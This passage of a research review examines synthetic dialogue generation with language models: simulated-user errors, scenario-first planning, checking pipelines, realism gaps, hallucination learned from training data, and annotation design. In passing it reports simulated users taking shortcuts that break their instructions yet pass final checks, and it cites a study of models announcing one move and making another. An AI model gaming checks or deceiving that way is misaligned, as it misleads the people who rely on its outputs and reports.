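### Whether the writer keeps to the scenario

Fixed facts help only if the writing model uses them. Much of the evidence on this comes from simulated users, models that play a user according to written instructions. Their task resembles that of a patient agent in the clinic call.

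Single replies can have a very low error rate. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), simulated users answer questions from an assistant working on a task for them. The researchers read 312 replies and judged 4 (1.3 percent) incorrect.

Whole conversations are harder. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) had Qwen3 235B, a large open model, play users who had to work through a set series of steps. The model failed in 137 of 500 runs. A model judge classed half of the deviations as "goal drift", in which the user skips a step, takes steps out of order or turns to a fallback option too early. A better simulation method cut the failures to 34.

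These results are compatible because rare errors add up over a conversation. If 1.3 percent of replies contained an error and errors were independent, 23 percent of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one. That is close to the 27 percent failure rate, but the match is partly luck because the tasks and models differ.

The mistakes are often omissions. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), models play users seeking information from a database of patient records, and the researchers rerun a simulation if the simulated user makes a mistake. In 41.8 percent of these errors, the user left out a detail the instructions required. In another 19.5 percent, the user ended the conversation before revealing everything. Only 15.6 percent involved actions that the instructions did not mention. The study also found that a model correcting one type of error could introduce another,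 because it could not satisfy all the instructions at once.

A detailed plan does not prevent departures either. In the finished dialogue that Khandelwal and colleagues print for the support-ticket plan, the user describes the problem first and gives an ID when asked, a harmless reversal of the planned order. Later the assistant searches for the ticket with an urgency of "medium", which is not in the plan and may be the tool's default, although the ticket's priority is "high". A real search for medium-urgency tickets would probably have missed this one, but here a model simulates the tool and returns the ticket anyway, so the conversation continues as if the search were correct.

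Many projects therefore check the writer's output. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) simulates patients for medical students to practise on, and uses a model to score each patient reply against the patient's information sheet and look for contradictions. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) gives a patient agent a persona and a doctor agent workflow rules, then runs quality control on the finished dialogues. It reports that the resulting dialogues are closer to real ones in information coverage, clinical compliance and naturalness. When a pipeline combines planning with checking, its overall results do not show how much each contributed.

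Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, isolated the effect of checking by comparing the same simulated user's turns before and after a checker and a fixer revised them. The revised turns had fewer detected defects, and human judges preferred them without knowing which version was which. The simulator already had its facts when it wrote the unrevised turns, so having the facts was not enough to prevent these defects.

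### What "success" means in a simulated home

*HomeFlow* (2026) seems to offer more direct evidence. It generates conversations for training assistants that control smart homes, and it compares three ways of doing so:

| Method | Generation success |
|---|---|
| Text-only role play | 86.33% |
| Blueprints | 92.43% |
| Blueprints with tree search | 96.48% |

A blueprint is a scenario with a user profile, the initial state of a simulated home, scenes from daily life, and conditions that the devices must meet at the end. For example, an air conditioner must be in heating mode and set between 23.5 and 24.5 degrees. The assistant's commands run in the simulated home, and a program checks the conditions. The system uses tree search to try several continuations from the same point in a conversation, such as three different assistant replies. It keeps the branches that meet every condition and reuses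 the beginnings they share with failed ones.

For the two methods with blueprints, success means that the devices ended up in the required state. Text-only role play has no blueprint and therefore no conditions to check, so its success must be defined differently, and the paper does not say how. The paper attributes role play's lower success rate to hallucination, but it does not count hallucinations for any of the methods.

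An appendix on preparing the training data suggests that the researchers used a different test for role play. A language model filtered the 20,000 role-played dialogues and kept 16,700, which is 83.5 percent rather than the reported 86.33 percent. Blueprints for the same 20,000 users yielded 17,500 dialogues, which is 87.5 percent rather than the reported 92.43 percent. If a model judged one method and a program judged the other, the six-point difference between the reported rates could come from the tests as much as from the blueprints.

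The second step, from 92.43 to 96.48 percent, is a fairer comparison because both methods have blueprints. However, the tree search makes more attempts at each blueprint and keeps the successful ones. Its higher rate shows that searching finds more successful conversations, but the writing model may be no more faithful in any single attempt.

A conversation can be flawed even if it ends in the correct final state. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of simulated users in shopping and booking tasks, describes cases in which the user took a shortcut that broke the instructions and the task still succeeded. The study's false positives are flawed dialogues that pass the final check, and their rate reached 64.7 percent for the worst combination of simulator and model. Similarly, a patient in the clinic call who recites the whole record in the first line would pass a check of the form alone.

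### Wording facts and composing them

The third premise is intuitively plausible. A model that writes the clinic call directly has to decide how old the patient is, make the patient sound that age, and keep the age consistent for the rest of the call. If the scenario is written first, the age is already in the prompt.

An older experiment supports a version of this. In *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Few-Shot Generation of Content-Grounded QA Conversations*, Sultan, Ganhotra and Fernandez Astudillo (2024) used a language model to generate conversations in which a user asks about a Wikipedia passage and an agent answers from it. The agent should say that it cannot find an answer if the passage does not contain one. In the simplest version, the model wrote a question and then an answer. In the others, it judged whether the passage could answer the question before writing the answer,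 and in some of these it also picked out the relevant sentences after making that judgment.

Falcon-40B wrote the conversations. In some versions, a second model, FLAN-UL2-20B, took over the preparatory steps. Each method produced conversations about 1,000 passages, with five questions in each. The faithfulness score comes from an automatic tool that rates how well each answer agrees with the passage.

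| Steps before answering | Model for these steps | Faithfulness | Questions answered | Answers copied verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.8 | 74.9% | 19.0% |
| Judge answerability | Same model | 72.8 | 69.6% | 17.3% |
| Judge answerability, select sentences | Same model | 80.6 | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Judge answerability | Second model | 86.5 | 47.6% | 20.9% |
| Judge answerability, select sentences | Second model | 88.6 | 51.9% | 50.8% |

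Dividing the work did little by itself. When Falcon-40B judged only answerability, faithfulness rose by just one point. When it also selected sentences, faithfulness rose by nearly nine points, but the share of answers copied word for word from the passage tripled. The larger gains required the second model, which was better at recognising questions the passage could not answer. Sultan and colleagues conclude that Falcon-40B hallucinated mainly because it misjudged such questions.

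The agent also became more faithful partly by answering less. The score excludes replies in which the agent says that it cannot find an answer, and the share of questions answered fell from 74.9 percent with the simplest method to 51.9 percent with the best one. If we loosely read the score as the percentage of answers that the passage supports, the simplest method gave about 54 supported and 21 unsupported answers per 100 questions, while the best one gave about 46 and 6. Losing some supported answers to remove most of the unsupported ones is probably worthwhile for training data, since a developer can generate more questions.

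Sultan and colleagues used only automatic measures, because having people annotate many long conversations is expensive. Falcon-40B is also a very weak model by current standards, and a newer one may not need a second model to determine when it should refuse. The experiment suggests that a separate reading step can help if the model used for that step is good at reading.

The closest test of a plan written by a language model is Wang and colleagues' own evaluation of *ToolFlow*. They chose tools either at random or by following links between related tools, and for each method they generated 8,000 dialogues with a plan and 8,000 without one. GPT-4 then rated 200 dialogues from each of the four sets on a scale from 1 to 5.

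| Choice of tools | Plan | Naturalness | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Yes | 3.72 | 3.91 | 4.92 |
| Related | No | 3.00 | 3.72 | 4.84 |
| Random | Yes | 3.51 | 3.88 | 4.87 |
| Random | No | 2.93 | 3.66 | 4.90 |

The plan made the dialogues clearly more natural and somewhat more coherent. It made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose by 0.08 with related tools and fell by 0.03 with random ones. This is only weak evidence against the third premise. All four accuracy scores are near the maximum, which left little room for improvement, and Wang and colleagues suggest that filtering had already removed most of the inaccurate dialogues. The plan also doesn't specify any values, so the agents had to make up just as many facts with it as without it. Four doctoral students also rated 50 of the dialogues, but only to test how closely GPT-4's ratings matched human ones.

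GPT-4 may also have been too lenient. When Khandelwal and colleagues used a version of the same rating prompt with an added instruction to penalise invented information heavily, their *ToolFlow* dialogues scored 3.27 for accuracy.

Zhu and Yang also compared their full method with direct generation, giving both the same scenario. Direct generation produced some pairs of identical dialogues, while over 70 percent of the full method's dialogues had a unique topic. But they measured variety rather than hallucination, and a varied set of dialogues can contain as many hallucinations as a repetitive one.

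Writing the scenario first could also add errors, because the dialogue can contradict or omit any fact in the scenario. A model that writes the clinic call directly can avoid mentioning the patient's age, but a model given a record with the age in it has to state it correctly. A long record could therefore lead to more errors per dialogue even if it led to fewer per fact.

### Real documents and model-written scenarios

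The evidence for the method comes from studies in which the facts existed before the model wrote anything. Sultan and colleagues used Wikipedia passages written by people, and Ge and colleagues based their dialogues on real ambulance reports. Their test of the separate planning and checking stages, in the ambulance study, relied on a model judge and automatic measures. If the writing model keeps to such a source, the dialogue is about as accurate as the source.

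A model-written scenario offers no such guarantee. If a model would have the nurse recommend amoxicillin when generating the dialogue directly, it might put the same recommendation into the scenario. The measured hallucination rate would then fall because the nurse's line agrees with the scenario, even though the scenario itself contains the error.

This concern applies to some facts more than others. A model cannot be wrong about the age of a patient who does not exist, but it can be wrong about medicine, write a record that contradicts itself, or produce patients unlike any a real clinic sees. A model-written scenario therefore gives decent protection against errors about the invented people but much less against errors about the real world.

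In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), models write the patient records so that nobody needs access to real ones. The process starts with a disease profile and adds details such as the patient's demographics, symptom severity and onset, other illnesses and lifestyle. Automated validators then check the result. Using synthetic records protects privacy, but it leaves no original record to compare a doubtful entry with.

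Errors can get through such checks. A sample blueprint printed in *HomeFlow* describes a woman who wants to practise handwriting in a room with dim, slightly warm light. She would like the light to be brighter and a cooler white, but the task derived from this scene describes it as already "too cool-toned". The final condition requires a cool white, so a conversation could pass the check even if the user complained about the wrong problem. The error may have happened in translation, but the blueprints are supposed to pass a consistency check by GPT-5.

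The quality of a check also depends on the model that performs it. When Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge of their medical scenarios, a model trained on the resulting data wrote weaker notes. Another model judged those notes, so this is only indirect evidence about the scenarios.

Still, moving an error upstream into the scenario can be useful if someone reviews the scenario, because it is shorter and easier to read than a dialogue. Hu and colleagues generate the fact sheet before the list of what the user will need, partly to make it easier to check whether each need has a basis in the facts. A nurse could review the clinic table in a few seconds and would spot a recommendation of amoxicillin much faster there than in a 40-turn conversation.

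Using real documents does not eliminate hallucination either. *MTRAG* (2025) includes synthetic conversations based on real documents, and hallucinated answers became more likely as the conversations got longer. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) turns the records of a patient's successive hospital admissions into conversations with a doctor. After each conversation, the model writes a summary using only what the speakers said. This summary becomes part of the input for the next admission, so the model is then working partly from its own text. If the model invents a diabetes diagnosis in the first conversation, the summary can carry it into the second, although the real records for the second admission may correct the mistake.

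### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies had people count the hallucinations in dialogues generated with and without a model-written scenario while everything else stayed the same. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, perhaps because a dialogue generated without a scenario has none to contradict, so counting statements unfaithful to the scenario is meaningless for it.

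One solution is to have every method produce the same thing, a dialogue with a completed form. For the clinic data, the experiment could compare four methods:

| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct generation | Writes the dialogue and the completed form in one response |
| Direct generation with revision | Does the same, then revises both in a second call |
| Model-written scenario | Completes the form in one call, then writes the dialogue in another |
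| Real record | Writes the dialogue from the form of a real, anonymised patient |

The comparison includes the revision method because scenario-first generation runs the model an extra time, and any extra run might help. All four methods should use the same model and produce dialogues with similar lengths, reasons for the call and numbers of completed fields. Otherwise direct generation could look better only because the model chose patients with little to report. The methods should use either no checker or the same one, with hallucinations counted before and after it runs, as in the comparison by Gholami and colleagues.

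Annotators who do not know which method produced a dialogue would then count three kinds of error: form entries that do not match the conversation, contradictions between turns, and false medical statements. They would also check each form for contradictions and medical errors, so that mistakes still count if they have moved from the dialogue into the scenario. *COMPASS* (2025), which tests assistants on tasks with many constraints, shows that such annotation is practical. It sampled 45 conversations and had an independent annotation service examine 198 simulated-user replies, tagging any hallucination or failure to follow the prompt.

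If 20 percent of directly generated dialogues contained an error and writing the scenario first halved that rate, the experiment would need only about 200 dialogues per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller effect would require many more.

If the scenario method produced fewer errors than direct generation but no fewer than direct generation with revision, the developer could get the same benefit by asking the model to revise its work. If it produced fewer errors in the form entries than both alternatives but just as many false medical statements, the scenario would make the labels more accurate without making the nurse's advice safer. If dialogues based on real records had far fewer medical errors than those based on model-written scenarios, the developer should spend the review time on the scenarios.

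## Whether faithful dialogues are realistic and useful for training

Even if such an experiment found almost no errors in dialogues written from scenarios, the dialogues could still be poor training data. Faithfulness means only that a dialogue agrees with its scenario. Realism is how closely the dialogue resembles the conversations that the trained system will handle. Diversity is how much the dialogues vary across the whole dataset, and training value is how much the data improves a model at a particular task.

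A clinic call can easily be faithful, realistic or useful for training without being all three. A patient who answers every question in one complete sentence, never hesitates and thanks the nurse each time may match the record perfectly and still sound like no real caller. A patient who says "Penicillin? No, hang on, that was my brother" sounds real but contradicts the record. A thousand copies of one excellent call would be both faithful and realistic, but a model would learn little more from them than from a single copy. Training value also depends on the task. The stilted calls might be good enough to train a program that fills in forms, but not one that has to cope with interruptions.

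### Contact-centre calls written from real paperwork

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2025) compared real calls to contact centres with synthetic versions in *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet*, later published as *Mirage* (2026). Each synthetic call had a scenario taken from a real call, consisting of a summary of what the customer wanted, the order of topics, the length, the language and a completed quality-assurance form. The form answers yes-or-no questions about the agent, such as whether the agent verified the customer's name.

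GPT-4.1-mini wrote the calls in English, Spanish, French and Canadian French. In the simplest method, which Devanathan and colleagues call "direct", it wrote each call from a scenario in one pass. Two other methods revised that draft, section by section or turn by turn, to add features such as hesitations and speech-recognition errors. The comparison also included *NoteChat* and a second multi-agent system.

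A model judge then labelled the real and synthetic calls on 17 metrics, covering emotion, language, interaction style and features of speech such as false starts. Some of the largest differences were these:

| Feature | Real calls | Synthetic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with "interactional" disfluency | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
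| Calls with excellent coherence | 50–60% | nearly 90% |

The synthetic calls are too cheerful, formal and tidy, and their agents are too eager to offer solutions. Real agents offered no solution in about 40 percent of their turns, often because they were listening, while synthetic agents spent most of their turns proposing a solution or explaining a process.

These frequencies are more informative than the study's significance tests, which depend heavily on sample size. In English, the tests found no significant difference between the one-pass method and real calls on the customer's emotional arc, despite a divergence of 0.206 (0 means identical distributions). The arc has one value per call and there were 50 calls, so even a large difference could escape detection. Repetition has a value for every turn, which makes tiny differences significant, so one of the revision methods failed to match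 real calls with a divergence of only 0.001.

A separate score measured how well each call reproduced its inputs. The one-pass method did best or tied for best on the customer's intent and the topics in all four languages. In English, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for intent and 0.86 for topics, but only 0.24 for disfluency. Devanathan and colleagues conclude that realism comes from the model and the generation method rather than from the call attributes. Their other tests mostly support this. The agents stayed too eager whichever attributes the researchers removed, and larger models wrote sentences of more realistic complexity but didn't get the disfluencies right. The attributes still helped somewhat, since the one-pass method lost its few matches with real calls without them.

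The researchers also tested the transcripts on a practical task, in which a model reads a call and answers the questions on the quality-assurance form. They used an optimiser to search for the best prompt, based on 612 example questions with their transcripts, and did not fine-tune the model. They ran the optimiser once with real transcripts and once with each kind of synthetic transcript, then tested the prompts on 4,184 questions about 756 other calls. Averaged over four models, prompts optimised on real calls reached a macro-F1 of 0.664, compared with 0.598 for the best synthetic method. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so that the more common answer does not dominate.) The gap was larger in the other languages than in English.

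Devanathan and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of realism, but unfaithful transcripts could explain part of it, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Each synthetic transcript kept the answers from the real call's form as its labels. If the real agent verified the customer's name but the synthetic agent did not, the label "yes" was wrong. A model judge scored the transcripts' consistency with the forms at 0.80 to 0.88 in English and 0.61 to 0.75 in Spanish, so some labels were probably wrong.

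### Whether patients respond to the counsellor

A fluent call can have the right facts, the right ending and a believable tone while its speakers hardly react to each other. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, the counselling study from November 2026, tests ten datasets for this problem. The human reference is ESConv, which contains 1,300 text chats between people with a personal problem and trained peer supporters. Two other datasets are partly real, four are synthetic sets from other projects, and three contain the study's own 2,050 synthetic dialogues. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these dialogues, with either one model or two agents per chat.

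A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled the emotion in each turn, and the researchers converted the patient's emotions into low, medium or high distress. They also sorted the counsellor's turns into eight strategies, such as asking a question, reassuring or making a suggestion. They then looked at every sequence of patient, counsellor and patient again, and asked how much the counsellor's turn helps to predict the patient's next state once the current state is known. The measure is conditional mutual information:

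I(X; Y′ | Y) = Σ p(y, x, y′) log₂ [p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y)]

Here X is the counsellor's strategy, Y the patient's current state and Y′ the next one. If highly distressed patients calm down 30 percent of the time whatever the counsellor does, the strategy carries no information about their next state. If they calm down 50 percent of the time after a suggestion and 10 percent of the time after a question, and the two strategies are equally common, it carries about 0.15 bits.

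Small samples produce some apparent information by chance, so the researchers shuffled the counsellor's turns among moments with the same patient state and subtracted the information that remained after shuffling. Timing can also mislead. If counsellors always make suggestions near the end and patients always cheer up near the end, the two will be correlated even if neither speaker listens to the other. The researchers therefore shuffled turns only within the same fifth of a conversation, which removes most of this effect.

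The table gives the corrected results, in thousandths of a bit, for the counsellor's strategy and for their emotion. It splits one dataset, Baseline, by method.

| Dataset | Who wrote it | Chats ending positively | Strategy | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 67.3% | 39.1 | 19.2 |
| AnnoMI | People performing demonstrations | 27.7% | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, model-written patients | 56.9% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
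| CACTUS | One model, from a plan | 78.2% | 39.9 | 9.4 |
| PsychEval | One model, from a plan | 48.0% | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| SimPsyDial | Two agents | 84.2% | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| PsyChain | Chain of agents | 88.2% | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Zero-shot | One model | 60.8% | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| Dual Agent | Two agents | 19.5% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Baseline | One model | 48.3% | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| Baseline | Two agents | 7.2% | 3.4 | 2.7 |

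Dialogues in several synthetic datasets end plausibly. The Zero-shot chats end positively almost as often as the human ones, but the counsellor's strategy carries about a third as much information about what the patient feels next. In every fully synthetic dataset, the counsellor's emotion carries significantly less information than in ESConv.

The Dual Agent chats were among the least responsive, even though each agent has to read the other's message before answering. They were also monotonous. 78 percent of them followed the same emotional pattern, in which the patient's high distress is never resolved, while the most common pattern in ESConv accounted for 30 percent of chats.

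The strategy scores for CACTUS and PsychEval do not differ significantly from ESConv's, which fits poorly with the study's conclusion. The researchers' explanation is that one model wrote both sides from a plan, so it could make the patient's next line fit the counsellor's. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and having one model write both sides cannot be enough by itself, since the Zero-shot chats were also written that way. The plan may have made the difference, which would be a reason to use planning, at least for anyone who cares only whether the text shows the right pattern.

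A low score does not prove that a machine wrote the dialogue, because people acted out the AnnoMI conversations and these still scored well below ESConv. AnnoMI's sessions aim to change habits rather than relieve distress. ESConv's supporters are peers rather than professionals, and they often talk about themselves, which the study's own counsellor agents were told not to do. The emotion scores, on which all the synthetic sets fall short, are stronger evidence.

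### What better prompts changed

The researchers next tried to close the gaps by adding instructions to the prompt. One instruction was that the patient should not recover merely because the conversation was nearing its end. Another was that the patient's next emotional state should respond to the emotional quality of the counsellor's last message. For each target, GPT-4o wrote 100 chats with the original prompt and 100 with the revised one. The last column shows how much of the gap with the human chats the revision closed.

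| Measure | Original | Revised | Human | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats ending positively | 53.0% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 35% |
| Point at which recovery begins (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 40% |
| Share of relief in the last fifth | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Turns that stay recovered afterwards | 40.7% | 46.4% | 53.4% | 45% |
| Distance from the human mix of emotional patterns | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0 | 51% |
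| Evenness of counsellor strategies | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 7% |
| Strategy information (thousandths of a bit) | 7 | 13 | 39 | 19% |
| Emotion information (thousandths of a bit) | 1 | 2 | 19 | 6% |
| Change in distress per counsellor turn | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 | 0% |

Instructions about the overall course of the chat worked fairly well, but instructions about how one turn should affect the next hardly worked. The apparent partial exception, the 19 percent for strategy information, did not hold up with newer models. The figure went from 10 to 9 with GPT-6.1 Sol, from 9 to 12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 11 to 8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of relief in the last fifth moved towards the human value with all three.

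A scenario works well for specifying the kind of thing that improved here, such as when a patient starts to feel better. Responsiveness is harder to specify in advance because it depends on the exact words of the previous turn. This may not matter much for a model that fills in a clinic's form, but a model trained to counsel people could learn when patients usually recover without learning which replies help them.

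### Style notes and human-likeness

Another remedy is to give the writing model more guidance on how people talk. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated over 6,000 chat dialogues about violence against women and girls for research on detecting abuse. Their pipeline builds a scenario using patterns from official reviews of domestic homicides, expands it into a timeline of events, and has GPT-5.2 role-play the chats. It also retrieves style notes on how a character types, how the tone changes as the abuse escalates, and what language goes with a particular crime, such as a stalker's surveillance talk.

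To test the notes, Lyu and colleagues generated ten scenarios with and without them. Two model judges, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Quality | GPT-5.2, with notes | GPT-5.2, without | DeepSeek, with notes | DeepSeek, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.07 | 4.05 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| Consistency with persona | 4.91 | 4.26 | 4.89 | 4.84 |
| Fidelity to the crime | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.67 | 4.33 |
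| Realism of the scenario | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.83 | 4.40 |

The notes had no measurable effect on human-likeness. Only one judge thought they helped characters stay consistent, and only the other thought they made the scenarios more realistic. There are also few ratings of scenario realism, since each judge gave one per scenario.

No person rated the versions without notes, so the comparison relies entirely on the model judges. Elsewhere in the same project, their ratings of fidelity to the crime were misleading. Four model judges gave a perfect 5.00 to dialogues that GPT-5.2 wrote without the pipeline and 4.99 to those from the pipeline. Human annotators, who read a smaller set, gave them 3.80 and 4.75, respectively. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* compared model judges with expert ratings of more than 10,000 turns by professional scriptwriters and found the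 judges unreliable. The safest reading of the style-note experiment is that it neither showed a gain in realism nor ruled one out.

### Whether models learn to hallucinate from their training data

Training on hallucinated dialogues could teach a model to hallucinate, whereas unrealistic ones may merely teach it too little. The early evidence comes from dialogues that people wrote. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets in which a speaker was supposed to pass on information from a given text. In a sample from one of them, Wizard of Wikipedia, 62 percent of responses contained something the text did not support. The rate was 81.2 percent for GPT-2 trained on this dataset and 36 percent for a model designed to stay close to the text, though that model often achieved its lower rate by copying chunks of the text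 regardless of what the other speaker had said.

The strict definition of unsupported content included opinions, feelings and personal experiences. These made up about half of the unsupported content in Wizard of Wikipedia, and many would be allowed as inventions in a synthetic dialogue. The comparison also does not show whether the data caused the models' behaviour.

*FaithDial* (2022), by some of the same researchers, comes closer to a causal test. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues had workers correct the unsupported responses in about 5,600 of the Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues, which raised the share of faithful responses from about 21 to 94 percent. Human raters found that a model called T5 hallucinated in 55.8 percent of responses when trained on the original data and in 23.2 percent when trained on the corrected data, even though the corrected set was only a third as large. So models do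 learn to hallucinate from faulty dialogues, but the data cannot be the only cause, because hallucinations were still about four times as common in the model's responses as in the corrected data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common training and testing methods also encourage hallucination, because they reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

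Fine-tuning on true statements can also make a model less accurate, if the statements are new to it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as they learn these facts, make more errors about things they already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* with 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts. The model then got 78 percent right on a test of other facts it had known beforehand, compared with 96 percent for a model trained only on familiar facts.

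Kaplan and colleagues also tried invented facts. Teaching a model that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece caused errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts that used random codes instead of names did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. This is probably because the model represents plausible invented names much like real ones, so learning about one disturbs the others. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, cut the loss from about 15 percentage points to 2.

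This is worrying because synthetic dialogues are full of plausible invented names. But *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most of these experiments tested closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory. The risk for dialogues probably depends on what the model's input contains during training. A form-filling model reads that the patient is allergic to penicillin and copies it into the form, so it has nothing to memorise. However, if an assistant is trained to write the nurse's lines, and the nurse says, "I see you rang us last Tuesday" when the input contains no record of that call, the assistant is learning to make such things up. Including the nurse's part of the scenario in the input should reduce this risk.

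Another option is to remove from the training data any claims the model cannot reliably recall. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) split 3,468 training answers into separate claims and asked the untrained model five questions about each claim, twice over. Another model then rewrote the answers to keep only the claims that the untrained model had recalled consistently. When the trained model wrote biographies, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 36.0 to 56.2 percent. However, the model refused 252 of 500 requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Training the model on its own unchecked answers brought no improvement (34.0 percent), although those answers might be expected to stay within what it can recall.

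### The test by training

Researchers usually measure the training value of synthetic dialogues by fine-tuning a model on them and testing it on real conversations held out from training. They compare it with a second copy of the model that was not trained on the synthetic data. If the second copy was not fine-tuned, a gain may mean only that the first copy learned the format of the answers. A copy fine-tuned on the same quantity of real dialogues is a much tougher comparison.

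Models trained on synthetic dialogues need to be tested on real conversations because they can learn patterns specific to the generated data. Lyu and colleagues trained a detector of manipulative conversations on 500 examples from human-annotated film dialogues, with and without earlier training on their synthetic chats. The extra training raised macro-F1 from 0.793 to 0.956 on held-out synthetic chats, but only from 0.674 to 0.689 on the film dialogues. Film dialogue is scripted, so this is only partly a test on real speech. The same reservation applies to the training gains reported by Stolte and Fetzer, *EMSDialog* and *ToolWeave*, which were measured on acted scripts, role-played consultations and a public test of tool use.

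A gain on real conversations would be good evidence that the dataset is useful, but it would not show that any given dialogue is correct. A model trains on thousands of examples and can learn from the sound ones despite the faulty ones. In *FaithDial*, for example, T5 hallucinated in 20.9 percent of responses when it was trained first on the original dialogues, where about four-fifths of the responses were faulty, and then on the corrected ones. It hallucinated in 23.2 percent when trained on the corrected dialogues alone. The difference is only about five responses out of 200, but the faulty data clearly did no great damage, and the automatic measures suggest that the model learned useful conversational skills from it.

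The test also misses errors that its scoring does not cover. Suppose the nurse tells every patient with a penicillin allergy that amoxicillin is safe. A model trained on these calls to fill in the clinic's form could do very well on real calls, because the form records the allergy but has no field for the nurse's advice. If another developer used the same calls to train an assistant that talks to patients, the assistant could learn to recommend amoxicillin to people allergic to it.

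## What human annotators are asked to judge

An annotator reading the clinic calls could catch the error in the nurse's advice on amoxicillin only if the developer asks about medical accuracy and the annotator knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Many developers don't ask such specific questions. Practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) described checking synthetic data as subjective and reliant on their intuition. Only a few had run small studies with experts such as doctors.

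### Four questions and what each one requires

Annotators can answer four different questions about a synthetic dialogue, and each requires its own materials and knowledge.

| Question | What the annotator sees | What the annotator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dialogue bear its intended label? | The dialogue and a blank form | What each field means |
| Does it match its scenario? | The dialogue, the scenario and the list of permitted inventions | How exact each field has to be |
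| Is it true of the world? | The dialogue and reference works | Medicine |
| Does it sound real? | The dialogue, preferably mixed with real ones | How patients and nurses talk |

A single "quality" rating combines all four judgments, so the developer cannot tell from the score which line to repair. For example, a fluent call with dangerous advice and a stilted but accurate one might both get 3 out of 5.

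Realism is the hardest of the four to ask about. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), the share of user turns rated natural was 11.9 percent for one annotator and 100 percent for another. Cohen's kappa was only 0.057, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Autorubric* (2026) reports 0.87 for naturalness, but it compared a second annotation with labels assigned while the examples were being written. Any examples made unnatural on purpose were probably easy to spot.

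Another approach is to mix real and synthetic dialogues, hide the source and ask annotators which are which. *IP-Dialog* (2025) did this with 100 of each, and takes the annotators' near-chance agreement (0.015) as a sign that the synthetic dialogues were as natural as the real ones. Low agreement alone doesn't show this, since annotators who clicked at random would produce the same figure. Showing it would take the share of correct guesses and some evidence that the annotators were trying.

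### Reading the dialogue before the scenario

The first two questions need separate passes. In the first pass, the annotator gets the dialogue and a blank form, without the scenario or the intended label. They fill in each field from the conversation, using "not discussed" and "unknown" where these apply. They also mark turns that contradict each other and, if qualified, judge the medical statements and the realism. The software then locks these answers.

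In the second pass, the annotator sees the scenario and marks contradictions, unsupported statements, omissions and broken constraints. The first pass can't replace this one, because an annotator who hasn't seen the scenario can't tell, for example, that a fever mentioned in the dialogue isn't in the patient's record.

The order in which annotators read the scenario and the conversation matters because they can't set the scenario aside once they have read it. Suppose the patient says, "I react badly to some antibiotics." An annotator who has just read "penicillin" in the record may take this as a mention of the penicillin allergy, while one who hasn't will enter "unknown" for the drug. The second reading is the relevant one for training because a model that fills in the form will have only the conversation.

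The annotator doesn't have to judge whether the label is right, because a program can compare the completed form with the intended one. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses this design to study models that announce a move and then make one. The labeller sees one message at a time, with no other information, and records which move the model announces. A labeller who knew the actual move might have looked for deception. Comparing the recorded move with the actual one then reveals any mismatch.

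For some questions, it is reasonable to show annotators the scenario from the start. Lyu and colleagues displayed a scenario summary and the characters' profiles beside each chat about abuse, and annotators could hardly have rated consistency with a persona without this information. But ratings collected this way don't test whether the chat alone supports its label.

### What a suggested label does to an annotator

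The best evidence on showing annotators suggested labels before they choose their own comes from an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). The workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mainly discussions in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted in the interface.

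| Measure, New York excerpts | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of majority labels with GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap of unanimous labels with GPT-4's | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |
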